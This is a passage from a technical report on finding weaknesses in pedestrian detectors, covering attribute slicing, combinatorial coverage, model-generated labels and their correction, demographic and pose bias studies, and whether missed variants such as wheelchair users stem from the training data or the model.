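For every source except the search, testers can use ordinary pedestrians from the same source as a control. Suppose a detector finds 15 of 50 wheelchair users in photographs from a search engine. If it finds 46 of 50 people on foot, at similar sizes, in photographs from the same search engine, the wheelchair is the likely reason for the misses. If it finds only 20, the detector has trouble with that kind of photograph, and the tester has learned little about wheelchairs. B-AIS had no such control group. Its nearest equivalent was the average over all headings, which included pictures of empty freeways.

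People should also see the test images before the detector does, for instance in the 0.2-second viewing test that Hu and colleagues used. If viewers miss the person, the tester removes the image. For a few hundred images this takes an afternoon, much less time than a developer would spend collecting data for a gap that exists only in badly drawn pictures.

For wheelchair users, a tester should start with real photographs, because *PMMA* and the X-World images already provide labelled ones. Simulation is worth the effort for combinations that few people have photographed, such as a wheelchair user on a dark road in rain. Generated and edited images are the last resort, for variants that have no photographs and no 3D model, which may well include a person in a Snoopy costume at a crossing.

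## Can weak variants be found in driving images that already exist?

Driving datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of pedestrians with boxes around them, so a tester can look for weak variants there before searching the web or building a simulation. The pictures come from cameras on cars, and the people in them appear at the sizes and in the light that a car has to cope with. What is usually missing is a record of which kind of pedestrian each box contains. Testing by attribute adds that record:

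1. Give every pedestrian in the test set a value for each attribute, such as adult or child, or dark or bright clothing.
2. Run the detector and note which pedestrians it finds.
3. Compute the miss rate for each slice.
4. Rank the slices by how far they fall short of the average.

Ranking by the shortfall alone would put tiny slices at the top, because a slice with one pedestrian whom the detector misses has a miss rate of 100%. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used a search algorithm called SliceLine, which weighs the shortfall against the size of the slice:

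score = α (e_S − e_D) / e_D − (1 − α) (n_D − n_S) / n_S

Here e_S and e_D are the error rates in the slice and in the whole dataset, n_S and n_D are the numbers of pedestrians in each, and α is 0.95 by default.

In the earlier example, a detector misses 239 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 40 of the 50 wheelchair users. The wheelchair slice would score 20.9, far above the 0.17 for a slice of 4,000 people in dark clothing with a miss rate of 3%. But SliceLine's default settings skip any slice with less than 1% of the data, which here means fewer than 100 pedestrians, so the search would never score the wheelchair users. A tester looking for rare variants has to lower that limit, and more slices will then look weak by chance.

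### Pairs and triples

A detector may find wheelchair users by day and people on foot at night but still miss wheelchair users at night. The tester therefore wants slices that combine attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight attributes with four values each allow 4⁸ = 65,536 complete descriptions, more than most test sets have pedestrians. Combining only two attributes gives 448 slices, from 28 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations of values each. Combining three gives 56 × 64 = 3,584. Each pedestrian belongs to 28 two-attribute slices and 56 three-attribute slices, so a modest test set can include them all.

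Software engineers call this combinatorial testing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of software failures, but notes that some faults appear only in larger combinations. Those studies predate the use of neural networks in cars and may not apply to these networks, so the figure is a reason to start with pairs but doesn't guarantee that pairs are enough.

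*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) uses ten properties, including the time of day, the road surface, rain, shadows and the pedestrian's pose, to describe an example scene in which a child crosses the road at an intersection. The properties allow 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after ruling out wet or icy roads without reflections. A free tool covered every pair of values with 21 tests and every triple with 73.

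Choosing 21 tests at random instead left an average of about 28 of the 321 possible pairs untested, and choosing 50 at random still left about three. A car that collects images by driving probably does worse than random selection, because the weather, streets and pedestrians it encounters don't vary independently.

They also measured how many pairs two existing datasets cover. Neither had detailed attributes, so they used the object classes and checked, for every two classes, whether the dataset has an image with both, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. The 34 classes of Cityscapes give 2,244 combinations, of which the training images cover 89.8% and the validation images 82.9%. A larger driving dataset from Audi covers 96.4% of its 2,812 combinations. Most of the gaps in the Cityscapes training images involve labels that never change, such as the licence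 plate, and the validation images contain no tunnels.

These percentages show which objects appear together, but not which kinds of pedestrian the images contain. Cityscapes has no wheelchair class, so its coverage could reach 100% without a single wheelchair user in the images. Coverage also depends on how the tester divides up the domain, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If each kind of image damage at each severity is a separate value of one factor, full pairwise coverage requires testing every combination of kind, severity and text variant. If kind and severity are separate factors, fewer tests are enough.

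One image is enough to cover a pair of attribute values, but a tester can't compute a miss rate from one pedestrian. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) therefore counts a combination as covered only if the data contain a minimum number of examples. Suppose the minimum is 50 and each attribute has four equally common values. If the attributes are independent, 800 pedestrians would supply about 50 for each pair, and 3,200 would supply about 50 for each triple. But if 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and, independently, 2% are in fog, only one in 10,000 is a wheelchair user in fog, and finding 50 would take about 500,000 pedestrians. For gaps like this, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose deriving the missing cases from the system's requirements and covering them with synthetic images.

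High coverage doesn't mean the tests will find many failures. *M³-Test* judges a test suite by the failures it exposes, partly because earlier work had found that activating more of a network's neurons doesn't always reveal more defects. For pedestrians, a coverage table is most useful for showing which slices have too few people to test.

### Labels from a model

Few datasets have the attribute labels a tester needs, and adding them by hand takes time. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, the image-and-text model discussed earlier, to supply them. They started from a fixed list of attributes based on a published ontology of pedestrians for automated driving. The list covers sex, skin colour, age, clothing colour, blur, occlusion, size in the image and, for railway scenes, whether the person is a construction worker. It doesn't include wheelchairs or other mobility aids, so the search could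 not have found a weakness on pedestrians who use them.

They cut each pedestrian out of the image and discarded the smallest, which neither CLIP nor a person could label reliably. For each attribute, CLIP then chose the value that best matched the picture, such as "young" or "adult". BDD100k, an American driving dataset, already had labels for occlusion, and the bounding boxes gave the size. A pedestrian counted as an error if the predicted region overlapped too little with the labelled one. SliceLine searched single attribute values and pairs of them for slices with an error rate at least 1.5 times the average. For the railway scenes, where the average was already high, a slice only had to reach the average. The search needs only the model's outputs, so this is a black-box test.

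The researchers checked CLIP's labels on 60 pictures for each value in each dataset. The table gives the share of correct labels for some of these values.

| CLIP's label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| White skin | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| Blurry | 71% | 63% | 87% |
| Not blurry | 48% | 95% | 84% |

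CLIP's labels "young" and "dark skin" are less reliable than "adult" and "white skin", as expected if young and dark-skinned pedestrians are rarer. If CLIP mislabels a few adults in every hundred as young, they can outnumber the children it labels correctly, as in the earlier example of wheelchair users in EuroCity Persons.

### What a wrong label does to a slice

Suppose that 60% of the objects labelled "wheelchair" really are wheelchair users, whom the detector finds 50% of the time, and that it finds 95% of everybody else. The tester sees a recall of

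0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68

and a detector that misses half of all wheelchair users passes a requirement of 60%. If only a quarter of the labels were correct, the slice would appear to have a recall of 84%.

A tester who knows how often the label is right can reverse the calculation: (0.68 − 0.4 × 0.95) / 0.6 = 0.50. Gannamaneni and colleagues derived a general version, in terms of error rates:

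e = [P₀E₁ − (1 − P₁)E₀] / (P₁ + P₀ − 1)

E₁ is the error rate among objects with the label, and E₀ is the rate among the others. P₁ is the share of objects with the label that truly have the attribute, and P₀ is the share of objects without the label that truly lack it. Wrong labels shrink the gap in error rate between the slice and the other objects to P₁ + P₀ − 1 times its true size, so the correction divides by that factor. When P₁ + P₀ is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information, and the method discards the slice.

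The correction magnifies errors in the estimate as well as the gap. An estimate of 60% from 60 checks has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the tester puts 54% or 66% into the formula instead of 60%, the corrected recall is 45% or 54%.

The formula also assumes that the labelling model's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which can be badly wrong. For example, a dataset might contain 100 wheelchair users, 50 close to the camera and 50 far away. The labelling model recognises only the nearby ones, and the detector finds 40 of those and 10 of the distant ones. True recall is 50%, but recall measured on the slice is 80%. Every wheelchair label is right, so the formula leaves the 80% almost unchanged. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that independence doesn't always hold in their data. Their full equation has terms for the dependence, but they left these out of the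 search because estimating them takes too much human labour.

The researchers first tried the correction on an artificial table of 200,000 rows with nine yes-or-no attributes and planted weak slices. When more than 80% of the labels were right, the search found nearly the same weak slices with or without the correction. With poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few of about 30 weak slices. Combining the corrected and uncorrected results recovered most of them but added some false ones. The wrong labels were generated at random, so the test conditions favored the independence assumption.

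A harder check used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with existing reference labels for 40 attributes. The check tested ViT-B-16, an image classifier that should have labeled every photograph "person". The classifier was right 94.4% of the time, and many of its errors were on pictures of people in hats, which it often labeled "artifact". The table compares error rates for four of the slices the search ranked highest.

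| Slice | CLIP's labels | After correction | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

The uncorrected figures were too low for all of the top seven slices, by 16 points on average. The corrected figures were off by 10 points, and usually too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is better than underestimating it when safety is at stake, which is fair as long as someone checks the slice before spending money on it. All seven slices involve hats, with additions such as "not bald" or "no goatee", so they amount to a single weakness.

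### Weak slices in three traffic datasets

The researchers then tested three models on pictures of streets and railways. The first is an object detector, and the other two are segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel.

| Dataset and model | Average error | Worst of the top five slices | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% |
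| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

All five of the top slices for BDD100k contain "not blurry", which is odd because sharp pictures should be easier. "Not blurry" is also the least reliable of CLIP's labels for that dataset. Only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones are right, so the correction divides any observed gap by 0.19, making it about five times larger. If both percentages were one standard deviation too high, the right factor would be 14. Part of the apparent weakness on sharp pictures may therefore come from the correction. The finding about partly hidden pedestrians is more believable, since the occlusion labels came with the dataset.

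The 100% error rate for RailSem19 has a similar problem. The printed gap between this slice and the average of 64.4% is 46 points, which implies an error rate of 110%. The correction apparently produced this impossible rate, and the published table caps it at 100%. The slice has only 173 pedestrians and depends on two unreliable labels.

In Cityscapes, CLIP labelled 997 pedestrians, 13% of those tested, as having dark skin. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, did not label skin tone in CityPersons, which uses the Cityscapes images, because they came across so few people with dark skin. They cite a share of about 1% for Germany. CLIP therefore probably also gave this label to people in shade. Gannamaneni and colleagues themselves mention the grey tones of the Cityscapes scenes, and the model may really be weak on poorly lit pedestrians.

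Even if the labels are correct, an attribute with a low score may not be what causes the misses. In *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, a post for the Lamarr Institute, Gannamaneni notes that the low score may come from an interplay of several attributes, such as location, contrast and occlusion. The obvious next step is to look at the images. At half a minute each, one person could relabel the 173 pedestrians in the RailSem19 slice in about an hour and a half.

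### Searching without a list

A search over a fixed list can find only the weaknesses on that list. Slice discovery methods start from the model's errors and look for common features. *Domino* (2022) defines a classifier's weak slice as one where the model's expected score is lower than its score on all other data by more than a chosen margin. Its example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and does badly on healthy lungs with a chest drain and on collapsed lungs without one. Doctors insert the drain as treatment, so the model has presumably learned to use it as a sign of collapse. A specification of lung disease might well leave out drains, and a search based on it would then miss this weakness.

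Domino computes a CLIP vector for each image, groups nearby images that share the model's errors, and then searches for phrases that describe each group. *VISLIX* (2025) adapts the idea to object detectors. It computes a vector for each missed object and each false positive, using a window twice the size of the box to include the surroundings, and clusters these errors. It then adds the correct detections near each cluster, so every slice gets a precision as well as a recall, which slicing by attribute can't provide.

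Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three such methods on the CelebA photographs:

- Domino's top slice had 11,726 photographs, an error rate of 62% and 64% of all the model's errors. Its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person" and a similar phrase about a choreographer.
- Spotlight's top slice had 4,050 photographs and an error rate of 92%, but the method provides no description. It also clusters the outputs of the tested model's final layers, so a tester who has only the detector's boxes can't use it.
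- SVM-FD returned a slice of 2,642 photographs with an error rate of 43% and described it as people wearing hats, which is right as far as it goes.

None of the three top slices overlapped much with the five that were worst according to the reference labels. That comparison favours the fixed list because the reference slices use only the nine attributes the researchers had chosen. Even a method that found a real weakness outside those nine would score badly, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. The complaint about the descriptions is stronger, because a developer who reads "choreographer" doesn't know what photographs to collect.

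A person can name a group after looking at it, but the name may be too broad. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on all images that fit the slice's name. Suppose a dataset has 100 wheelchair users and the detector misses ten, eight of them at dusk. A clustering method groups those eight with two similar wheelchair users that the detector found. The tester sees ten wheelchair users in the group and reports a recall of 20% for wheelchair users, but recall for all 100 is 90%. The discovered group is a good hypothesis, but the tester has to check it by computing recall on every wheelchair user in the dataset.

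Recent methods combine the two approaches by letting a model propose the attributes. *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes for the images, searches their combinations for weak slices without enumerating them all, and tries to predict errors beyond the images at hand. *GH-ESD* (2025) deals with detection and segmentation, where a method has to consider each object and its position relative to others. It also introduces a benchmark with labelled weak slices, which earlier benchmarks for these tasks lacked. Developers can use a readable attribute such as "pushing a cart" to decide what to photograph. But all these methods depend on the test images, so they can't find a weakness on wheelchair users if the dataset contains none.

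### Children, women and skin tone

Hand-made labels avoid the problems of CLIP's labels, and researchers have used them mainly to compare how often detectors miss pedestrians of different ages, sexes and skin tones. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults and 24 missed women more often than men, but only the difference by age was statistically significant.

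Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age and 16,070 by sex, and they agreed closely. For skin tone, Li and colleagues used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100k. They left out pedestrians who were less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. The table gives miss rates averaged over the eight detectors.

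| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap between miss rates for children and adults is large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The better detectors have a larger relative gap. Faster R-CNN, which had the lowest average miss rate, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, a ratio of five. PRNet, the worst overall, missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults, a ratio of 1.4.

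The images contain only 591 children, and the printed percentages are consistent with a total of 71 at night, so the night-time figure is uncertain by several points. Children are also smaller than adults, and Li and colleagues show that missed pedestrians tend to have small boxes. Comparing adults and children of the same height in pixels would show whether anything besides size matters. Missed children are in danger whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy, since a detector that struggles with small boxes may need sharper images more than it needs pictures of children.

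The detectors missed women about as often as men by day and 3.4 points more often at night, a difference that was significant for six of the eight detectors. In the version of the study with these figures, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people, by an average of 0.44 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite the study under an earlier title, *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, which suggests the opposite.

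Other work suggests the same for ordinary photographs. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that YOLO11, a recent general detector, finds about 82% to 83% of people, with little difference by sex, ethnicity or skin tone. But Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images in *WIDER-FAIR* and found that face detectors do notably worse on Black people.

Skin-tone figures also leave out many of the people who are hardest to see. In the BDD100k labels that *InsightBoard* (2026) uses, skin tone is unknown for 6,614 people, light for 2,883 and dark for 847, so the comparison covers about a third of them. In one of the YOLO11 study's datasets, about 10% of the images have no skin-tone label, and the paper says this is why recall averages 3 points higher when broken down by skin tone than by sex. For that to explain the gap, recall must be about 30 points lower on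 the unlabelled images than on the labelled ones. If detectors were worse for dark-skinned people only in poor light, a comparison that leaves out unlabelled people could easily miss it.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found weak slices in attributes that few people would think to list. They calculated the poses of 194,909 pedestrians in EuroCity Persons from existing joint-position labels. For example, a pedestrian's legs count as apart if a knee bends by more than 12 degrees. The same rule applies to every pedestrian, so the pose labels don't depend on a model's predictions.

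Across eight detectors, they found more misses for people with their legs together, with straight arms or seen from the side. None of these is rare. About 39% of the pedestrians had their legs together, which usually means standing still, and 31% were side-on, which is how a car sees someone crossing in front of it. Since almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, they also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap between two proportions:

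h = 2 (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

For the miss rates in the table above, h is 0.43 between children and adults and 0.03 between women and men.

Detectors also missed pedestrians more often when joints were hidden, especially in the lower body. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, missed 5.6% of all pedestrians. Its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible, and 5.2 points higher when the right shoulder was hidden. Parked cars usually hide the knees but not the shoulders, so a tester should have a slice for people who step out from between parked cars.

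## Is the gap in the training data or in the model?

A developer who knows that a detector misses wheelchair users still has to decide how to fix it. Filming wheelchair users on real streets takes time and money, and it won't help much if the training data already contain plenty of them. Combining the two B-AIS comparisons gives the four cases introduced at the start, each with its own next step.

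| Training data | Detector | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the variant | Finds it | None, except to repeat the test after each retraining |
| Contain the variant | Misses it | Check the labels and the number of examples, then rebalance the data or change the model |
| Lack the variant | Finds it | Rely on this with care, and test harder conditions |
| Lack the variant | Misses it | Collect images and retrain |

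A detector that finds a variant missing from its training data may be relying on the variant's resemblance to pedestrians in the data. It might find wheelchair users by day because their heads and shoulders look like those of people on foot, but miss them at dusk or at a distance. The next version of the detector could also stop finding them. Adding some images of the variant to the training data is an easy precaution.

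Any of these cases can be a false result caused by the testing tools. The data seem to lack wheelchairs if the translator model has no word for them, and the detector seems to miss them if the test images are poor. Both errors can affect the same variant, such as guide canes, because translators and image generators learn from the same kind of web captions. The tester then concludes that canes are absent from the data and missed by the detector, which is the strongest case for collecting new images, even though the data may contain canes and the detector may find them. The controls described earlier, with known photographs for the translator and ordinary pedestrians for the detector, should therefore come before any repair.

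Even when both findings are right, they give only a likely cause. To confirm it, a developer can train two detectors that differ only in whether their training data includes the variant.

### Leaving out tow trucks and haze

Vonderhaar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with their ontologies for emergency road vehicles. They trained three YOLOv8 detectors, each on 504 images. The complete training set had 84 images with tow trucks and 20 with haze, most of which they had added with software. Another set had no tow trucks, and the third had no haze. They then tested the detectors on 30 images that showed only tow trucks or haze.

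| Training set | Tow trucks identified (of 16) | Hazy images identified (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | 10 |
| No tow trucks | 0 | Not reported |
| No haze | Not reported | 6 |

The tow truck result was almost certain in advance, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. "Tow truck" was one of the detector's six vehicle labels, and a detector can't learn to use a label without examples. A pedestrian detector trained without wheelchair users, however, still has the label "pedestrian" and may apply it to them.

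Haze is a closer parallel to a variant of a pedestrian, since it changes how a vehicle looks but not which label is right. The detector trained without haze identified 6 of the 15 hazy images and did much better in light haze than in heavy. The detector trained on the complete set handled both light and heavy haze. This suggests that a missing variant can weaken a detector without making it fail every time, and that the weakness grows as the images become less like the training data.

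The evidence for this is weak. If the two detectors were equally good and their results independent, a difference of at least four images in this direction would still occur about 14% of the time. The overall scores also changed more than the haze can explain. Recall fell from 59% with the complete set to 46% without haze, while precision rose from 41% to 74%, although only 20 of the 504 images contained haze. Training runs on so few images probably vary a lot by chance.

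Vonderhaar and colleagues suspect that the complete set had too few hazy images to make a larger difference. The set had passed their check because it contained some. A tester who records that a variant is present should therefore also record the number of examples.

They also cite a study that trained one pedestrian detector with images of wheelchair users and another without, which is the right comparison for this report's main example. The most useful result from such an experiment is recall for wheelchair users alone, because overall accuracy can rise just from adding training images.

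### Chosen images against random ones

To separate the effect of a variant from the effect of extra images, an experiment needs a control that adds the same number of images at random. Barzamini and colleagues included one in the study that produced the 57 text triples. They started with CityPersons, which lacked many of the specifications they had derived, and looked in four other datasets for images with the missing ones. They found 2,797:

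- 1,194 from EuroCity Persons
- 803 from CrowdHuman
- 512 from WiderPerson
- 288 from Caltech

Of these, 1,992 went into training, nearly doubling the roughly 2,080 training images from CityPersons. The rest went into the validation set (used for tuning) and the test set. The researchers trained YOLOv3, a predecessor of YOLOv8, on CityPersons alone, on CityPersons plus the chosen images, and on CityPersons plus the same number of random images from the combined datasets. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on the test set, first averaged over several IoU thresholds and then at two single thresholds.

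| Training data | mAP, averaged | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| With random images | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| With chosen images | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The images chosen by specification raised the average score by 12 points, and the random images raised it by 10. So about 2 points came from the method of choosing, and the rest came from having more, and more varied, images. On the validation set, the random images account for 4 of the 7 points gained.

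Barzamini and colleagues write that with random images they "observed about +1 mAP improvement". If they mean the gain over CityPersons alone, this doesn't match their charts, which show gains of 10 points on the test set and 4 on the validation set. If they mean the extra gain from choosing the images, the figure is closer to their charts, which show 2 and 3 points, but such a small gain would weaken their conclusion that the choice matters. They also trained Faster R-CNN, whose test score rose from 0.30 to 0.39 with the chosen images. They didn't train it with random images for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the choice.

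The test set favoured the chosen images. Of its roughly 841 images, 395 came from the same pool of images with missing specifications, so nearly half the test was pictures from datasets that the original detector had never seen, including web photographs of crowds. Training on random images from those datasets would teach the detector what such pictures look like, which probably explains most of the improvement.

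Choosing images by variant may still help, despite the experiment's result. Some of the "missing" specifications were probably errors of the scene-graph model, and images chosen to supply them would be little better than random ones. An average over all pedestrians also hides progress on rare variants. A fair test would compare recall on each added variant between a detector trained with chosen images and one trained with random images.

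### B-AIS's two halves and its retraining

B-AIS makes both of the comparisons in the four-case table, but Barzamini and Rahimi did not apply them to a single system. They checked the Wikipedia collection WIT for dataset gaps and OFA, which had not been trained on WIT, for model gaps. This is a sensible way to try out both comparisons, but neither result can explain the other.

B-AIS counted walking disabilities as covered in WIT but missed by OFA. OFA was not trained on WIT, so this is no evidence about OFA's training. If it had been, the result would mean that training failed to teach a variant that the data contained. To diagnose OFA, the tester would have to search OFA's own training data, or train a new model on WIT and test that.

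Barzamini and Rahimi then retrained OFA on 1,502 WIT images for five headings whose captions had been too dissimilar to "pedestrian": trains, racial protest, costumes, walking disabilities and background. B-AIS had just flagged costumes as missing from WIT, so the training images for that heading may not have shown any costumes.

The researchers then ran the retrained model on the same 311 web pictures and report that the scores of the missing headings improved "by a total of 36%". That figure is the sum of five increases in similarity (0.02, 0.06, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.09), which average 0.07. The published scores also allow a comparison with the eight headings left out of the retraining.

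| Headings | Similarity to "pedestrian" before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrained | 0.24 | 0.31 | +0.07 |
| Eight not retrained | 0.33 | 0.40 | +0.08 |

The headings without new images improved as much as the others. The largest increase, from 0.26 to 0.51, was for car technology faults, which received no new images. If the new images had filled particular gaps, the improvement should have been concentrated in the headings they were meant for.

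A more likely explanation is that the wording of the captions changed. For the picture of people in front of a train station, the retrained model's caption adds that they wear face masks and that the station is in London. Training on Wikipedia captions probably made the model's captions longer and more specific, which changed their similarity to "pedestrian" for every kind of picture.

Testers also can't use B-AIS's own rule to check whether the repair worked, because the rule compares each heading with the average, which the retraining raised from 0.27 to 0.36. All five retrained headings are above the old average but below the new one, so the rule would flag them all again. To check a repair, a tester needs a fixed threshold.

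### Why a detector misses what its data contain

When a variant is present in the data and the detector still misses it, several causes are possible, and they call for different remedies.

The missed kind of pedestrian may be rare and look like something common, as a person in a wheelchair looks like a person on a bicycle. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 people on bicycles, labelled "rider", and 20 people in wheelchairs, labelled "pedestrian". A detector that labels every person with wheels "rider" is wrong about only 20 of these 2,020 people, or 1%, so learning to label wheelchair users correctly would reduce its training error very little. The developer can add more wheelchair users or repeat the existing ones during training.

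The training labels may be wrong for the purpose. Some wheelchair users may have no box. Others may be labelled "rider" instead of "person", as the Cityscapes rules require, and a detector trained only on the "person" boxes would then learn to ignore them. Adding images labelled the same way would reinforce the error, so the developer should correct the labels before collecting more.

A detector may also miss people because they are small or hidden. In *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues trained a Cascade R-CNN detector on EuroCity Persons and tested it on other images from the same dataset. Its log-average miss rate was 6.6% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, 13.6% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall, and 33.3% for those only 20% to 65% visible. EuroCity Persons has about 200,000 boxes,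 so a lack of pedestrians in the training data can't be the whole explanation, and a sharper camera may help more than another thousand images.

Finally, the detector's design may prevent it from detecting the variant. Hasan and colleagues note that Caltech and CityPersons use boxes with a fixed width-to-height ratio, and that some pedestrian detectors build this restriction into their predictions. Suppose a detector draws only boxes whose width is 0.4 times their height, which suits a person on foot. A wheelchair user seen from the side may need a box 110 pixels high and 100 wide. No box the detector can draw has an IoU above 0.496 with that one, so the evaluation records a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. More training data would not fix this, so the developer has to remove the restriction. A tester can spot the problem by checking whether the boxes are in the right place but too narrow.

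### The same data in different detectors

One way to tell whether the gap comes from the data or the model is to train a second detector on the same data. If it finds the variant, the data contain enough examples, and the problem is in the original detector or its training. If every detector misses the variant, the data are the most likely cause, although the images may just be too difficult.

Hasan and colleagues' results show how this works for whole datasets. They compared detectors designed for pedestrians with general object detectors, testing each on the dataset it had trained on and on a different one. The table gives log-average miss rates for reasonably visible pedestrians. BGCNet is a pedestrian detector, Cascade R-CNN is a general one, and both use HRNet to extract image features.

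| Trained on | Tested on | BGCNet | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | CityPersons | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Caltech | Caltech | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| CityPersons | Caltech | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Caltech | CityPersons | 41.4% | 36.5% |

BGCNet has a lower miss rate than Cascade R-CNN on the dataset it trained on, but a higher one on the other dataset. In each comparison, both detectors had the same training data, so the difference must come from the detectors and how the researchers trained them. Hasan and colleagues argue that pedestrian detectors are too closely tailored to the benchmarks on which their designers compete.

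The training data matter more when they are poor. Cascade R-CNN misses 11.2% of the CityPersons pedestrians after training on CityPersons and 36.5% after training on Caltech, which has only 1,273 distinct people compared with 19,238 in CityPersons. This 25-point gap is five times the gap between the two detectors in the last row.

A third comparison changed only the feature-extracting network. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman's web photographs and tested it on Caltech. With HRNet, it missed 3.4% of all pedestrians and 11.2% of small ones. With Swin Transformer, a newer kind of network, it missed 10.1% and 37.2%. The HRNet version learned to find most small pedestrians from the same photographs that a tester with only the Swin version might reasonably have blamed for showing too few distant people.

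New training data can also reduce one weakness while worsening another. Cascade R-CNN trained on Caltech missed 6.2% of Caltech's pedestrians overall, 7.4% of the small ones and 55.3% of the heavily hidden ones. Training it on CrowdHuman instead lowered the overall figure to 3.4% and the figure for heavily hidden pedestrians to 32.3%, but raised the figure for small ones to 11.2%. A developer who adds images of one variant should therefore rerun the tests for all the others.

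The best results came from training on varied images and then on images like those the car's camera will record. Cascade R-CNN missed 9.7% of the pedestrians in CityPersons after training first on Wider Pedestrian, a collection from the web and surveillance cameras, and then on EuroCity Persons. It missed 11.2% after training on CityPersons itself. This suggests that photographs of wheelchair users from hospitals or the web could be a useful start, as long as the training ends with street scenes.

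These comparisons change the camera, the country and the crowds at once, so they can't show which kinds of pedestrian cause the misses. To apply the method to a variant, a tester has to compare the detectors' recall on that variant.

### When the training data are secret

A buyer who has only the finished detector can get indirect evidence about its training data by testing it on several public datasets. If it does well on CityPersons and badly on EuroCity Persons, which also shows European streets from a car, the buyer might guess that the training data resembled CityPersons and that training on images like those in EuroCity Persons would help.

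Hasan and colleagues' figures show how unreliable that guess can be. They tested Cascade R-CNN and CSP, a pedestrian detector, on EuroCity Persons.

| Trained on | CSP | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| EuroCity Persons | 19.4% | 6.9% |

After training on CityPersons, CSP misses 9.4% of the pedestrians in CityPersons and Cascade R-CNN misses 11.2%, but both do much worse on EuroCity Persons. Training on EuroCity Persons removes most of the problem for Cascade R-CNN and almost none of it for CSP. CSP did learn from those images, since it then missed only 11.5% of the pedestrians in CityPersons. Its trouble with EuroCity Persons must come from its design or from how the researchers trained it. Only retraining reveals this difference between the detectors, and a buyer usually can't retrain them.

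If the training data are secret, the supplier may have trained the detector on the buyer's test pictures without the buyer knowing. The detector could then recognise wheelchair users in those pictures but not on the street. Taking new photographs for the test and keeping them unpublished avoids this.

The buyer can also ask the supplier for information that doesn't involve sharing images. The most useful facts are the number of training examples of each variant, the label given to wheelchair users, and recall for each variant on images kept out of training. A supplier who can't say how many wheelchair users are in its training data has probably never checked, which is a good reason to test that variant thoroughly. The buyer can reject the detector without knowing why it misses a variant, but the supplier needs to know the cause to fix it.

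## How sure can a tester be that a variant is really missed?

A buyer who rejects a detector for missing wheelchair users has seen it fail on one set of images. Those images give only an estimate of the miss rate the buyer cares about, which is the rate over all the wheelchair users a car may meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that every detector fails on some image, so one failure doesn't make a detector defective and testers have to judge the results statistically.

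### How many images are enough?

B-AIS had only three pictures of people in costumes. Suppose a detector finds the person in all three. If its true miss rate for costumes is p, the chance of no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The miss rate at which this chance falls to 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector misses no one in three images of people in costumes, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than 63% of such people. For larger sets of n images, the limit is close to 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 images without a miss.

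If the detector misses k of n images, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With p̂ = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

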